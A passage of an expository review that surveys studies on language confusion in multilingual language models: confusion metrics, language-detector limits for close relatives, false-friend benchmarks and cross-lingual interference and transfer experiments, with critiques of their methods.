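|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.05 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.24 | 2.08 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| 1% | 99% | 4.57 | 4.56 |

When only German is expected, the score correctly rises as the share of German falls. When both German and English are expected, the even mixture gets the best score of the five, and output that is 99% German scores as badly as output that is 99% English. This is because the first sum penalises every expected language that makes up only a small part of the text, and German and English can't both make up most of it.

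Chen and colleagues compared the entropy with the line-level pass rate for eight models and 14 languages, using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. The correlation was −0.83 overall, −0.72 for monolingual prompts and −0.87 for cross-lingual ones, so models and languages with high pass rates tended to have low entropy. Under the published formula, the cross-lingual correlation should have been weaker than the monolingual one. The actual calculation may therefore treat English differently from the formula.

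Even if the correlation is accurate, it shows only that two automatic measures agree about the same answers. If the language detectors make similar mistakes, those mistakes affect both measures. The word-level correlation was weaker, at −0.5. Chen and colleagues point out that the WPR covers only English words in languages with non-Latin scripts, while their measure counts words of every language.

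Some of their conclusions need checking. They report higher entropy for languages in non-Latin scripts, but they list Vietnamese and Indonesian among these languages, and both use the Latin alphabet. They also link confusion to longer prompts, but on the cross-lingual prompts, the collection with a median length of 18 words produced less confusion in most languages than the one with a median of 15.

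### Errors that a character test misses

For the benchmark's nine languages in Latin script, the word check looks only for characters from outside that script. It would flag a Chinese character in a Portuguese answer but miss a Spanish word there, or an English word in an Indonesian answer. GPT-4o's average WPR of 99.8% on these languages is therefore almost no evidence of whether it mixed them. The published WPR averages cover only six languages, all in non-Latin scripts, for which the program searches for words from an English dictionary. That search would usually miss a German word in a Russian answer too.

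Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, measured how much a character test can miss. They gave Llama 3 8B news articles to summarise in eight languages, with a prompt in each language that didn't specify the language of the summary. They then tested the summaries both ways:

| Wanted language | Wrong by characters (tokens) | Wrong by fastText (lines) |
|---|---|---|
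| Russian | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Thai | 86.0% | 99.8% |
| French | 0.24% | 47.1% |

The percentages are based on different units, but this can't explain the French result. Nearly half of the lines were in the wrong language, and the character test detected almost none of them because they were in Latin letters. The model is old and was already known for falling back to English, which makes it useful for checking the character test, however newer models behave.

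Choo and colleagues chose languages for which a character test works better, and only nine of the 10,937 flagged words they inspected were false alarms. They also consider missed errors practically impossible, which is too optimistic. Japanese uses Chinese characters, so the test would probably miss a Chinese word in a Japanese answer. Persian and Arabic also share most of their letters, so it could miss words from one in the other.

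Marchisio and colleagues acknowledge that the 100-token limit also makes the comparison between languages uneven. If a tokeniser cuts Hindi into small pieces, the model can write fewer Hindi words within the limit, and a shorter text has fewer places where the wrong language can appear.

### How detectors handle close relatives

A character test can't separate Portuguese from Spanish, so the line-level scores depend on language identification. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fastText method turns each word and each short sequence of letters into a list of numbers, adds the lists together and feeds the total to a simple classifier. In a long Indonesian passage, many small clues add up, such as *karena* instead of the Malay *kerana*, but a short line may contain none.

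Fedorova and colleagues built OpenLID-v3, a detector based on this method that covers 194 languages. Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two official written forms of Norwegian, were among their hardest cases. For Nynorsk, *precision* is the share of texts labelled Nynorsk that are Nynorsk, and *recall* is the share of Nynorsk texts that the detector labels correctly.

| Test collection | Bokmål, precision / recall | Nynorsk, precision / recall |
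|---|---|---|
| FLORES+, clean translated sentences | 97.6% / 96.8% | 98.4% / 98.2% |
| Nordic DSL, noisy sentences from Wikipedia | 96.0% / 83.2% | 92.0% / 96.9% |
| SLIDE, sentences that may have several correct labels | 88.7% / 87.0% | 89.7% / 84.6% |

The problem almost disappears on FLORES+, a standard test for language detectors, but the same detector missed about one Nynorsk sentence in seven on SLIDE. Swedish, which is easier to tell from the others, scored above 96% on both measures on SLIDE, while Danish scored slightly lower than the two forms of Norwegian. Fedorova and colleagues recommend a detector trained specifically on Bokmål and Nynorsk for telling the two apart.

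Some of the answers counted as errors are correct, because a text can be valid in both Nynorsk and Bokmål. A native speaker reread the 406 Nynorsk samples in another collection, FastSpell, and found that 163 of them, or 40%, were also correct Bokmål. Many were fragments of web pages, such as menu items. One typical sample, "Levering 15. juli 2018" ("delivery 15 July 2018"), is too short to show which of the two it is. A test that allows one answer per text will count even a good detector as wrong about half the time on such samples. With both labels allowed, OpenLID-v3 reached an F1 score of 92.2% for Nynorsk but only 71.9% for Bokmål, so it still missed many of the texts the speaker had accepted as Bokmål or applied the label to texts that weren't.

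The language detector OpenLID-v2 had a category for Serbian only in Cyrillic, so it labelled Serbian in Latin letters as Bosnian or Croatian. People who inspected a large collection of web text sorted by OpenLID-v2 found that half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian. Such collections are used to train language models, which can learn the confusion from the labels. Its successor, OpenLID-v3, has a category for Latin-script Serbian, but in a test on Twitter users it identified only 31% of the Serbian ones. It never assigned a user the same language as GlotLID, another widely used detector, did.

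The benchmark does not use OpenLID-v3, and its 15 languages include neither form of Norwegian. It also has no Malay prompts, so it can't measure how often models answer Malay questions in Indonesian. Most of its languages are not closely related, which makes them easier for the detector to tell apart but means the benchmark measures little of the confusion between close relatives.

### Are the low Indonesian scores real?

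A closely related language, Malay, may nevertheless affect the Indonesian scores. Eight models in the 2024 test had a monolingual average of 98.6% or more, and all eight did worst on Indonesian, scoring from 92% to 97%. The models, which come from Meta, Cohere and OpenAI, may share a weakness, or the detector may mislabel some good Indonesian as Malay. As with Norwegian, some lines may also be correct in both languages.

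Even a small error rate in the language detector could account for most of a model's apparent failures. Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 Indonesian questions in Indonesian, and the detector wrongly rejects 3% of those answers. It rejects about 30 good answers along with the 10 bad ones, so the model scores 96% instead of 99%, and three quarters of its apparent failures are detector errors.

The cross-lingual scores suggest that detector errors don't explain all the failures. GPT-4o passed on only 85.4% of the requests for Indonesian, its lowest score for any language, but Llama 3.1 passed on 97.1%, its highest, so the detector can evidently recognise most Indonesian text. It might still reject one model's Indonesian more often than another's, for example if that model prefers words that Indonesian shares with Malay.

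Malay also can't explain the very low scores of the weaker models. Llama 3 passed only 21% of the monolingual Indonesian questions, but it did even worse in Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, and its usual mistake was to answer in English.

The open question is therefore about the few percent of answers that the strong models fail, and that share also varies by chance. In five runs of the original Command R+, the monolingual Indonesian score ranged from 95% to 99%. A pass rate doesn't record which language the detector assigned to a failed line, so it doesn't show whether the line was labelled Malay or English. The missing check is to read the failed answers. With 100 Indonesian questions per model, the eight strong models produced 43 in total, which an Indonesian speaker who also knows Malay could read in an afternoon.

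## Test sentences with words that two languages share

Suppose someone writes in Tagalog that they saw a *pagi* (stingray) at the beach, and a chatbot replies in good Tagalog with a remark about the morning. The model has given *pagi* its Indonesian meaning, "morning". A check of output language like those described above would miss this mistake because the whole reply is in Tagalog. To find such mistakes, researchers write sentences around words that two languages share, then ask the model what the shared word means or whether it fits the sentence.

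### How StingrayBench makes an odd sentence

Cahyawijaya and colleagues built a test called StingrayBench for four language pairs: Indonesian and Malay, Indonesian and Tagalog, Chinese and Japanese, and English and German. Native speakers collected shared words from dictionaries and from Wiktionary's lists of false friends, and removed some that were not false friends. They also collected *true cognates*, which in this test means shared words with the same meaning. Historical linguists call any two words with a common ancestor cognates, even if their meanings now differ. The test has 446 items with false friends and 259 with true cognates.

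Only the Indonesian and Malay words had to match exactly. Words in the other language pairs could differ by a capital letter (English *arm*, German *Arm*), by one letter (Indonesian *aku*, Tagalog *ako*, both "I") or in the modern forms of their Chinese characters (Chinese 图书馆, Japanese 図書館, both "library").

The item for *pagi* took three steps:

1. An Indonesian speaker wrote *Pagi ini saya begitu senang* and translated it into English as "This morning, I feel so happy".
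2. A Tagalog speaker translated that as *Ako ay masaya ngayong umaga*.
3. The Tagalog speaker replaced *umaga*, "morning", with *pagi*. The new sentence means roughly "Today's stingray, I feel happy".

Most false friends have two items, one in each direction, but a word like *pelatih*, whose meanings in Indonesian and Malay only partly differ, has just one.

In one task, the model receives both sentences and picks the more appropriate one or answers that both are appropriate. In the other, it receives one sentence and labels the shared word as correct or incorrect there. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy on the first task and 50% on the second.

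### Which language the models favoured

Cahyawijaya and colleagues computed two scores from a model's accuracy in each language, a₁ and a₂:

comprehension = √((a₁² + a₂²) / 2)

bias = (arctan(a₂ / a₁) − 45°) / 45°

A bias of 0 means that the model is equally accurate in both languages, −1 that it is right only in the first, and +1 that it is right only in the second. For example, a model with 80% accuracy in Indonesian and 40% in Tagalog has a bias of −0.41 and a comprehension score of 0.63. A model with 60% accuracy in both has a bias of 0 and a comprehension score of 0.60. Both models average 60%, but the first has a higher comprehension score because the formula squares the accuracies, which raises the score when they are uneven.

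The best models of 2024, including GPT-4o mini and the larger version of Aya-23, scored at least 90% on comprehension of true cognates. On false friends, most models scored close to chance.

The tendency to favour the language with more resources is less clear in the detailed results. Two models, mT0-XXL and Cendol mT5 XL, leaned strongly towards English, Indonesian and Chinese, while Llama 3.1 and 3.2, BLOOMZ and the smallest mT0 leaned towards the other language in each pair. All these leanings appeared on true cognates. Every model had a low bias on false friends, as expected if they did about equally badly in both languages.

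Models did best on English and German false friends. They did worse on Indonesian and Malay than on Indonesian and Tagalog, even though training collections usually contain more Malay than Tagalog. Larger models were no better at telling the Malay words apart. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suspect that Indonesian and Malay are too similar. The other words in *Ako ay masaya ngayong pagi* are Tagalog, which helps to rule out the Indonesian meaning. In a Malay sentence, many of the neighbouring words are also Indonesian words, so an occasional sentence may make sense as Indonesian. But the two pairs have only 134 and 100 false-friend items, and a gap of ten points could be due to the choice of words.

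### Newer models on Arabic and Hebrew

A program that always answered "both sentences are appropriate" and "yes, the word is correct" would get a perfect score on true cognates without reading the sentences. The scores on true cognates and false friends therefore have to be interpreted together.

*When Similar Means Different* (Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni, 2026) makes this possible for newer models. It uses a similar design for Arabic and Hebrew, with 858 true cognates, 364 false friends and 636 loanwords such as *sushi*. Hebrew *lechem* and Arabic *lahm*, for example, are false friends because the first means "bread" and the second means "meat". Each false friend appears in two questions, one where only the Arabic sentence makes sense and one where only the Hebrew sentence does. The last column below shows the calculated score that a model would get on false friends if it did not distinguish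 them from true cognates and chose "both" equally often for each.

| Model | True cognates | False friends | False friends if never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 35.6% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 57.7% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.7% | 58.0% | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 91.5% | 50.8% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.1% | 8.1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 17.0% | 50.1% | 42% |

GPT-4o was clearly not guessing, since it chose "both" for nearly all the true cognates, even though its 35.6% is close to chance for three options. It detected about a third of the false friends and accepted most of the rest. The near-random scores on StingrayBench may also hide some ability. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 detected more than half of the false friends, which is a real improvement but still leaves many errors. DeepSeek rarely chose "both", so its 50.1% is about what it would get by picking one of the two sentences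 at random.

Recognising that two words are false friends is a different skill from noticing a false friend in a sentence. When Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the two words, it correctly labelled 71.4% of the false friends, twice its score with sentences. GPT-5.4 scored lower with the words alone (47.0%) than with sentences. Writing the sentences in Latin letters reduced GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on the sentence task from 79.0% to 24.3%, so its ability to handle these words depends heavily on their being in their usual script.

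Liang and colleagues conclude that models rely on similar surface forms. This is harder to accept for Arabic and Hebrew than for Indonesian and Tagalog, because *lechem* and *lahm* have no characters in common when written in their own scripts. Shared tokens therefore can't explain the errors in Arabic and Hebrew, although *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) found that Dutch and English false friends became less alike inside a model when each language had its own vocabulary entry for them. The models may instead accept odd sentences of any kind. A control that replaces the right word with an unrelated one would show whether they do, but neither benchmark includes such sentences.

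Some of the labels are also disputable. Two linguists checked 149 of the Arabic and Hebrew pairs and disagreed on 23, nearly always about whether a pair was a true cognate or a false friend. If the two words share a meaning, "both" may be a reasonable answer.

### Single words and whole sentences

Psychologists have long used shared words to study bilingual readers, who recognise cognates faster than other words. They are slower with *interlingual homographs* (false friends), such as *gift*, which means "poison" in German. The usual explanation is that both languages become active at once, which speeds up recognition when the meanings agree and slows it down when they don't.

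Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, adapted these experiments for five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They paired English with Spanish, French and German. In the first task, the model saw two words and decided whether they had the same meaning. Here are four of the models:

| Model | Cognates (same meaning) | Translations spelled differently (same meaning) | Homographs (different meanings) |
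|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.4% | 65.1% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.6% | 72.5% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.2% | 71.6% | 29.1% |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 21.9% | 9.8% | 90.0% |

BLOOMZ answered "different" almost every time, so its score of 90.0% means little. The other three models mostly judged by spelling. When the two homographs were spelled identically, Llama 3.1 was correct on 6% of the French pairs, 3% of the German pairs and none of the Spanish pairs. When the spellings differed slightly, these scores rose to between 24% and 38%.

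In the second task, the model chose between two meanings of a single word. For Spanish *embarazada*, the options were "pregnant" and a definition of "embarrassed". Cognates no longer had an advantage. Averaging the detailed results gives scores of 56% for cognates, 58% for differently spelled translations and 56% for homographs, but the study's text reports about 70% for all three.

Tanwar and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble retrieving meanings at all, but their English results suggest a problem with the test. Llama 2 chose the right meaning of English words 20% of the time, below the 50% that guessing would give, and Llama 3.1 did worse in English (56%) than in French (74%) or Spanish (73%). These models are unlikely to know English words less well than French ones, so they may have had trouble with the answer format or the wording of the English definitions.

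The third task put homographs into sentences in the other language, such as "She bought a colorful 'balón' for her child." Spanish *balón* means "ball", but the sentence was written for the English word "balloon". Llama 3.1 had to name the word's language, explain its meaning and decide whether the sentence made sense. Two linguists sorted its free-text answers by language and meaning, and a third linguist settled their disagreements.

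| Language of the word | Language of the sentence | Named the language correctly | Gave the English meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 75% | 69% |
| German | English | 69% | 60% |
| Spanish | English | 77% | 66% |
| English | French, German or Spanish | 73% | 62% |

The model identified the language about equally well in all four cases, but it still gave the English meaning for 55% of the words it identified as French, German or Spanish.

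Tanwar and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.1 uses context well in English sentences and poorly in others. The table also fits a simpler explanation, that the model tends to choose English meanings, which suit the English sentences and not the others. Context does have some effect, because the model chose the fitting meaning more often when the sentence strongly suggested it. The non-English sentences may also have been worse, since GPT-4 wrote the originals in English and the researchers translated them with help from Google Translate.

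A test sentence can also allow more than one meaning. A child can have a colourful ball or a colourful balloon, and a bilingual speaker who says *balón* in an English sentence probably means a ball. The study's other *balón* sentence is a fairer test because the object floats into the sky.

### Misread words in ordinary tasks

Hand-made sentences isolate one mistake. The grammar is sound and only one word is out of place, so a wrong answer is easy to interpret. But hardly anyone writes "Today's stingray, I feel happy". StingrayBench mostly measures whether a model notices misused words, whereas users need it to understand words they have used correctly. A model that tolerates misuse could accept the stingray sentence and still understand *pagi* whenever it is used correctly. StingrayBench also uses words chosen because they are confusing, so an error rate of 40% on the test doesn't show how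 many ordinary sentences a model misreads.

In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) looked for foreign meanings without first putting them in a sentence. They asked 16 models for five meanings of each of 100 words in nine languages, and had another model check the answers against dictionaries. Between 20% and 41% of the meanings were wrong, depending on the model, and about 70% of the wrong ones appeared in English dictionaries. In one example, someone uses a *cravate*, French for "necktie", to pull a horse's saddle, apparently because English "tie" can also mean a cord. *Cravate* and "tie" don't look alike, so models can give a word an English meaning even when the spellings differ.

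These percentages are not error rates in everyday use either. Many words don't have five meanings, so the models had to invent some. Badanin and colleagues also started from English words with unusually many meanings, which makes a match with an English dictionary more likely.

*DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on mathematics, science, reading, summarising and translation in 12 Southeast Asian languages. In Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines, *lawas* means "week", but in the related language Cebuano it means "body". In several wrong answers to Ilocano arithmetic problems, the model had started reasoning about bodies or health instead of time. Professional translators had written the problems in normal Ilocano and had not chosen *lawas* to confuse the model.

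Han and colleagues describe this type of failure as uncommon, but they don't give a count or name the models that failed this way. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model, solved 96.4% of the arithmetic problems in the eight languages with less training text, so misread words can have caused wrong answers on at most 3.6% of them. Gemma 3 27B solved only 68.8% of the Ilocano problems, so misread words could have caused wrong answers on up to 31.2%.

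They also suggest that models may confuse Thai with Lao and Indonesian with Malay in the same way, but this is conjecture, since they report no examples from either pair. Even for Ilocano, the *lawas* error is still an anecdote. Measuring its rate would require counting how often each model reads the word as "body" across all the problems that contain it, including those with a correct final answer.

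## Whether kinship or script makes languages confusable: correlation and training studies

Ilocano and Cebuano, the two languages in which *lawas* has different meanings, descend from a common ancestor and share an alphabet, so the *lawas* error doesn't show whether kinship or script is responsible. To separate the two, some researchers compare the confusion scores of already trained models with tables of language similarity. Others train many small models on chosen combinations of languages, which gives better evidence of cause but is less informative about large chatbots.

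### Confusion scores and similarity tables

Chen and colleagues, who proposed language confusion entropy, also tested whether their scores follow linguistic typology, the classification of languages by structure. They drew similarity tables from databases of grammar, sounds, vocabulary and descent. Some of the tables record which meanings a language expresses with a single word, such as Russian *ruka*, which covers both "hand" and "arm". Two languages count as similar in these tables if they group many meanings in the same way, even if their words look different.

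For each language, Chen and colleagues converted its confusion scores with other languages into shares that add up to 1. They did the same with its similarity scores and compared the two sets of shares by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is language x's share of the confusion and Q(x) is its share of the similarity. The divergence is 0 if the shares match exactly. If two languages have 60% and 40% of the confusion but 30% and 70% of the similarity, it is 0.19. These are some of the averages for the Language Confusion Benchmark:

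| Basis of the similarity table | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Shared word meanings (WordNet), dense vectors | 0.149 |
| Inventory of sounds | 0.165 |
| Grammar and other structure (WALS) | 0.195 |
| Basic vocabulary (ASJP) | 0.586 |
| Shared word meanings (WordNet), yes-or-no lists | 1.137 |
| Geography | 1.598 |
| Descent | 12.831 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models easily confuse languages that group meanings in similar ways, and that shared ancestry predicts confusion poorly. But the result for meanings depends on how the data is stored. Dense vectors, which compress the data into lists of mostly non-zero numbers, matched the confusion best. Yes-or-no lists of almost the same WordNet data matched it less well than grammar, sounds and basic vocabulary did.

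A low divergence can also arise without any real link between similarity and confusion. Suppose a language's confusion falls on four others in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If a similarity table gives all four the same score, the divergence is 0.11, lower than any value above. Chen and colleagues don't report a control with equal scores, so the best results may only mean that both confusion and similarity were spread fairly evenly.

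### Zeros in the table for descent

The formula would divide by zero if a similarity share were zero, so Chen and colleagues' program adds 0.0000000001 to every share. A table of descent probably contains many zeros, since some pairs of languages, such as French and Turkish, have no known common ancestor. Chen and colleagues don't test how much the added constant matters, but a calculation with invented numbers gives a rough idea of its effect.

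Suppose a model confuses German equally often with each of the benchmark's 13 other target languages. Six of them (French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Hindi) belong to the same family as German. If the table gives these six equal similarity to German and the other seven none, the divergence is 10.7. With a constant of 0.001 instead, it falls to 2.0, although neither the languages nor the confusion has changed.

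The published value of 12.8 almost certainly comes from such zeros. The divergence is a weighted average of logarithms, so it can reach 12.8 only if at least one language's share of the confusion is about 370,000 times its share of the similarity. Ordinary differences in similarity aren't that large. The poor result for descent is therefore at least partly an artefact of the constant. Descent may still be a worse guide than grammar, but a fair comparison would need a measure that can handle zeros.

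### Detectors and scripts

The confusion scores themselves may favour similarity tables based on vocabulary. When GPT-4 Turbo answered questions in the language of the question, its word-level entropy was 0.87 for French and 0.95 for Spanish, but only 0.01 for Korean. Yet at least 99% of its answers in each of these languages passed the line test. The detector probably couldn't place single words such as *table*, which is both French and English; it is less likely that GPT-4 Turbo filled its French with foreign words. Related languages share many such words, so the detector's mistakes can create a correlation between similarity and confusion even if the model never confuses the languages.

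The higher confusion that Chen and colleagues report for non-Latin scripts disappears when the languages are grouped correctly. Their line-level scores on cross-lingual prompts average 0.225 for the seven languages they list as non-Latin and 0.175 for the other seven. Moving Vietnamese and Indonesian to the Latin group and Russian to the non-Latin group changes the averages to 0.200 for Latin scripts and 0.201 for non-Latin scripts.

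Indonesian strongly influences this result. Its score of 0.349 is the highest, possibly because the detector labels some good Indonesian as Malay. Without Indonesian, the Latin average would be 0.178, so these scores are weak evidence for or against an effect of script.

### Reconstructing text from embeddings

Chen and colleagues found a clearer link in experiments on *embedding inversion*. Many search systems store each passage of text as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An attacker who obtains an embedding can try to reconstruct the passage by training a model on other passages whose embeddings are known. This model produces a first guess at the text, and a second model revises the guess to bring its embedding closer to the stolen one.

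Chen and colleagues trained such models on 12 languages, singly and in pairs, and tested them on 20. They measured reconstruction quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap of word sequences with the original from 0 to 100. The table shows their final results, averaged by what the two training languages have in common. The confusion scores are for test languages outside the training pair.

| Training pair | Number of pairs | Confusion entropy | BLEU |
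|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, different scripts | 8 | 3.14 | 8.5 |
| Same script, different families | 2 | 3.35 | 9.9 |
| Different family and script | 8 | 2.51 | 8.2 (6 pairs) |

Chen and colleagues report that training on similar languages led to more confusion and somewhat better reconstruction, though all the BLEU scores are low. No pair of languages shared both family and script, and only two pairs shared a script, so the experiment can't show which of the two has more influence.

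The last row includes Chinese with Japanese, which belong to different families but share many characters. This pair produced the most confusion of all 18. Without it, the row's averages are 2.33 for confusion and 8.5 for BLEU. The link between similarity and confusion then becomes stronger, but reconstruction is no longer better for pairs that share only a family than for unrelated pairs.

The entropy can also be low when a model fails completely. A model trained on Hindi, when given Hebrew embeddings, wrote 92% Hindi, 3% English and 3% Marathi, with no detectable Hebrew. This output scores about 0.2 if the formula skips absent languages. When given German embeddings, the same model wrote 34% German mixed with English and Hindi, which scores about 2.4. The model did better in German, but its score is about ten times worse. More confusion after training on similar languages may therefore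 mean a wider mixture of languages, not more text in the wrong one.

This affects another of their findings, about the balance of training data. The attack model was adapted from Google's mT5, and Chen and colleagues compared each test language's share of mT5's original training data with its confusion score. For languages outside the attack training, the correlation was 0.76, so languages with more data tended to have higher scores. They conclude that languages with little data are less prone to confusion. But a language can also get a low score if the model hardly writes it. For example, a model trained on Arabic often produced English when given Meadow Mari, a language of Russia that was missing from mT5's data.

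### Training on every pair of 83 languages

Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, measured cross-lingual interference, the loss of quality in one language caused by training the same model on another. They trained a small model for each of 83 languages and for each of the 3,403 possible pairs. The models were encoders, which read text but don't write it. Each had two layers and learned to predict hidden words from one million sentences per language. The interference that language B causes in language A is

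I(A, B) = (L_A − L_AB) / L_A

where L_A is the prediction loss in A of a model trained only on A, and L_AB is the loss in A of a model trained on both. If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2, the score is −0.1. A negative score means that B did harm.

Every score was negative except for a slight gain for Bosnian from Croatian. Croatian did not gain from Bosnian, and Serbian, which is in the collection only in Cyrillic, gained from neither. Interference was often asymmetric. Welsh, for example, interfered little with other languages but was harmed a good deal by them.

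Part of the harm probably comes from training every model for the same 10,000 steps, since a model trained on two languages presumably spent only about half of them on each. The differences between language pairs are therefore more informative than the fact that nearly all the scores are negative.

Alastruey and colleagues found no general advantage to pairing languages of the same family. Most partner languages did little harm to Semitic and Germanic languages, but most did harm Celtic and Turkic ones. Languages with the same script interfered less with each other. However, the family averages mix the effects of kinship and script. The 12 Indo-Aryan languages in the collection use seven scripts, and the four South Dravidian languages use four, so most pairs within these families differ in script. A better test would compare related and unrelated languages that share a script.

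To check whether the scores matter in practice, Alastruey and colleagues trained larger, 24-layer models on 20 million sentences per language and had them classify requests by the user's intention. They chose partner languages that had caused either little or a lot of interference in the small models.

| Accuracy in | Alone | One partner, low interference | One partner, high interference | Four partners, low interference | Four partners, high interference |
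|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 45.8% | 42.7% | 40.2% | 36.4% | 36.2% |
| Burmese | 52.9% | 51.0% | 50.2% | 47.0% | 46.5% |
| Dutch | 44.6% | 43.5% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 36.6% |

The small models correctly predicted which partners would do more harm. But when there were four partners, the choice of languages changed scores by less than half a percentage point, while training on five languages instead of one lowered them by 5.9 to 9.6 points. Script did not reliably predict which individual partners would be harmful. Xhosa was among the harmful partners for Dutch, although both use the Latin alphabet.

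### Why similar languages can help and confuse

Chen and colleagues found more confusion after training on similar languages, while Alastruey and colleagues found less interference between languages that share a script. These findings are compatible because the two scores measure different things. Confusion scores measure which language a model writes in, while interference scores measure how well it predicts text that is already in the right language. Most of those predictions may involve words or patterns that two similar languages share.

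Suppose an Indonesian text has 100 tokens, 95 of which would be equally suitable in Malay. The other five differ between the languages, as Indonesian *karena* differs from Malay *kerana*. Suppose also that adding Malay to the Indonesian training data raises the probability of each shared token from 20% to 22%. For each of the other five, the probability of the Indonesian token falls from 50% to 40%, and the Malay token gains those 10 percentage points.

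The average loss, computed as −log p, falls from 1.56 to 1.48, an interference score of +0.05, so by this measure Malay has helped. But a model that samples its words from its predicted probabilities now has about a 41% chance of writing a Malay word in at least one of the five places. These invented numbers illustrate how similar languages can improve each other's training and still be hard to keep apart.

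### Larger models and more languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how 38 languages affect one another in models with two billion parameters. Their score allows for the time that a bilingual model spends on its other language:

transfer score = (2d − b) / d

Here d is the amount of text a model trains on when it learns the target language alone, and b is the amount the bilingual model needs to reach the same loss, half of it in the target language. If d is 42 billion tokens and b is 75.6 billion, the score is +0.2. A score of 0 means the second language neither helped nor harmed.

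Indonesian and Malay helped each other at this scale, as did Swedish and Norwegian. Pairs that shared a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that didn't. Unlike Alastruey and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues also found an advantage for languages of the same family, though a smaller one. The larger models may have had room to learn more of what related languages share, but the difference could also come from the two studies' different kinds of model and different measures. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 of the pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

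Across all pairs, how much one language helped another didn't predict how much help it received in return (correlation −0.11). Pairs with a common family and script, such as French and Spanish, were much more symmetrical. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Hebrew was among the top five for 11, although few languages share its script, so similarity doesn't fully explain which languages help most.

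Adding languages also uses a model's capacity. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total to keep the loss in each language unchanged. Each language then needs 32% less text than before, because it benefits from the others, but training still takes about 3.8 times as much computation.

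### Shared words

Longpre and colleagues suspect that a common script helps mainly by letting languages share tokens. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) reports that Japanese text improved a model's Chinese much more than Spanish text did, although neither language is related to Chinese. The paper attributes this to the large overlap between Japanese and Chinese vocabulary.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether shared vocabulary helps, as *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) points out. In ordinary training data, languages that share many words also tend to be similar in other ways. In *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025), Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues separated the effect of shared vocabulary from that of other similarities by changing only the tokens' numbers, not the text or how it was split into tokens. If both languages contain the token "pie", a model normally looks up the same embedding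 for both. They could give the second language's "pie" a new number, so the model had to learn it as a separate token.

Kallini and colleagues trained 24 small generative models, each on English and one other language. The two languages shared either all their common tokens, only the half with the most similar meanings, only the half with the least similar meanings, or none. The researchers then taught each model in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in the other language, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

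| Tested in | All shared | Similar meanings only | Different meanings only | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, the models carried over almost nothing from one language to another, even from English to German. Sharing tokens with different meanings helped more than sharing none, but sharing tokens with similar meanings helped even more in Chinese and Arabic. Many of these were English words that appear in Chinese or Arabic text, so even languages in different scripts can have useful tokens in common.

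False friends still affected how some models represented tokens. When the only tokens English shared with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili had different meanings in the two languages, the models represented those tokens as more alike than tokens with similar meanings. This did not happen with Spanish or German, perhaps because the more similar context helped the models separate the meanings. Kallini and colleagues measured how well the models transferred a skill, not how often they wrote in the wrong language. Separate tokens might reduce language confusion, but the results suggest that they would also make transfer much worse.

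Even a rule of grammar seems to transfer between languages only when they share words. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, used sentences such as "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", where the verb must agree with "dogs", not with the nearer noun "donkey". They trained small models first on a language whose text included such revealing sentences, then on English text without them. The table gives the gain in accuracy on English test sentences over models that had never seen the revealing sentences.

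| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.5 points | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| German | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Russian | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

In the first row, every English word had a new number in the second stage. The models were therefore learning a language with the same grammar, yet they carried over hardly any of the rule. Sharing a thousand tokens restored the effect. The gains are small, however, and the best models reached only about 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Yamaguchi and colleagues also froze most of each model during the second stage, so a model that can adjust all its parameters might depend less on shared words. On a smaller set of naturally occurring sentences, only the gain from English to English was reliable.

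Sharing tokens doesn't in itself make a model switch languages. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* found that bilingual models generally kept Dutch and English contexts apart. When the two languages shared embeddings, words that exist in both, including false friends, which differ in meaning, became easier to predict than words that exist in only one. The study attributes most of the effect to frequency, since shared word forms appear in the text of both languages.

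## Studies of the model's internal workings

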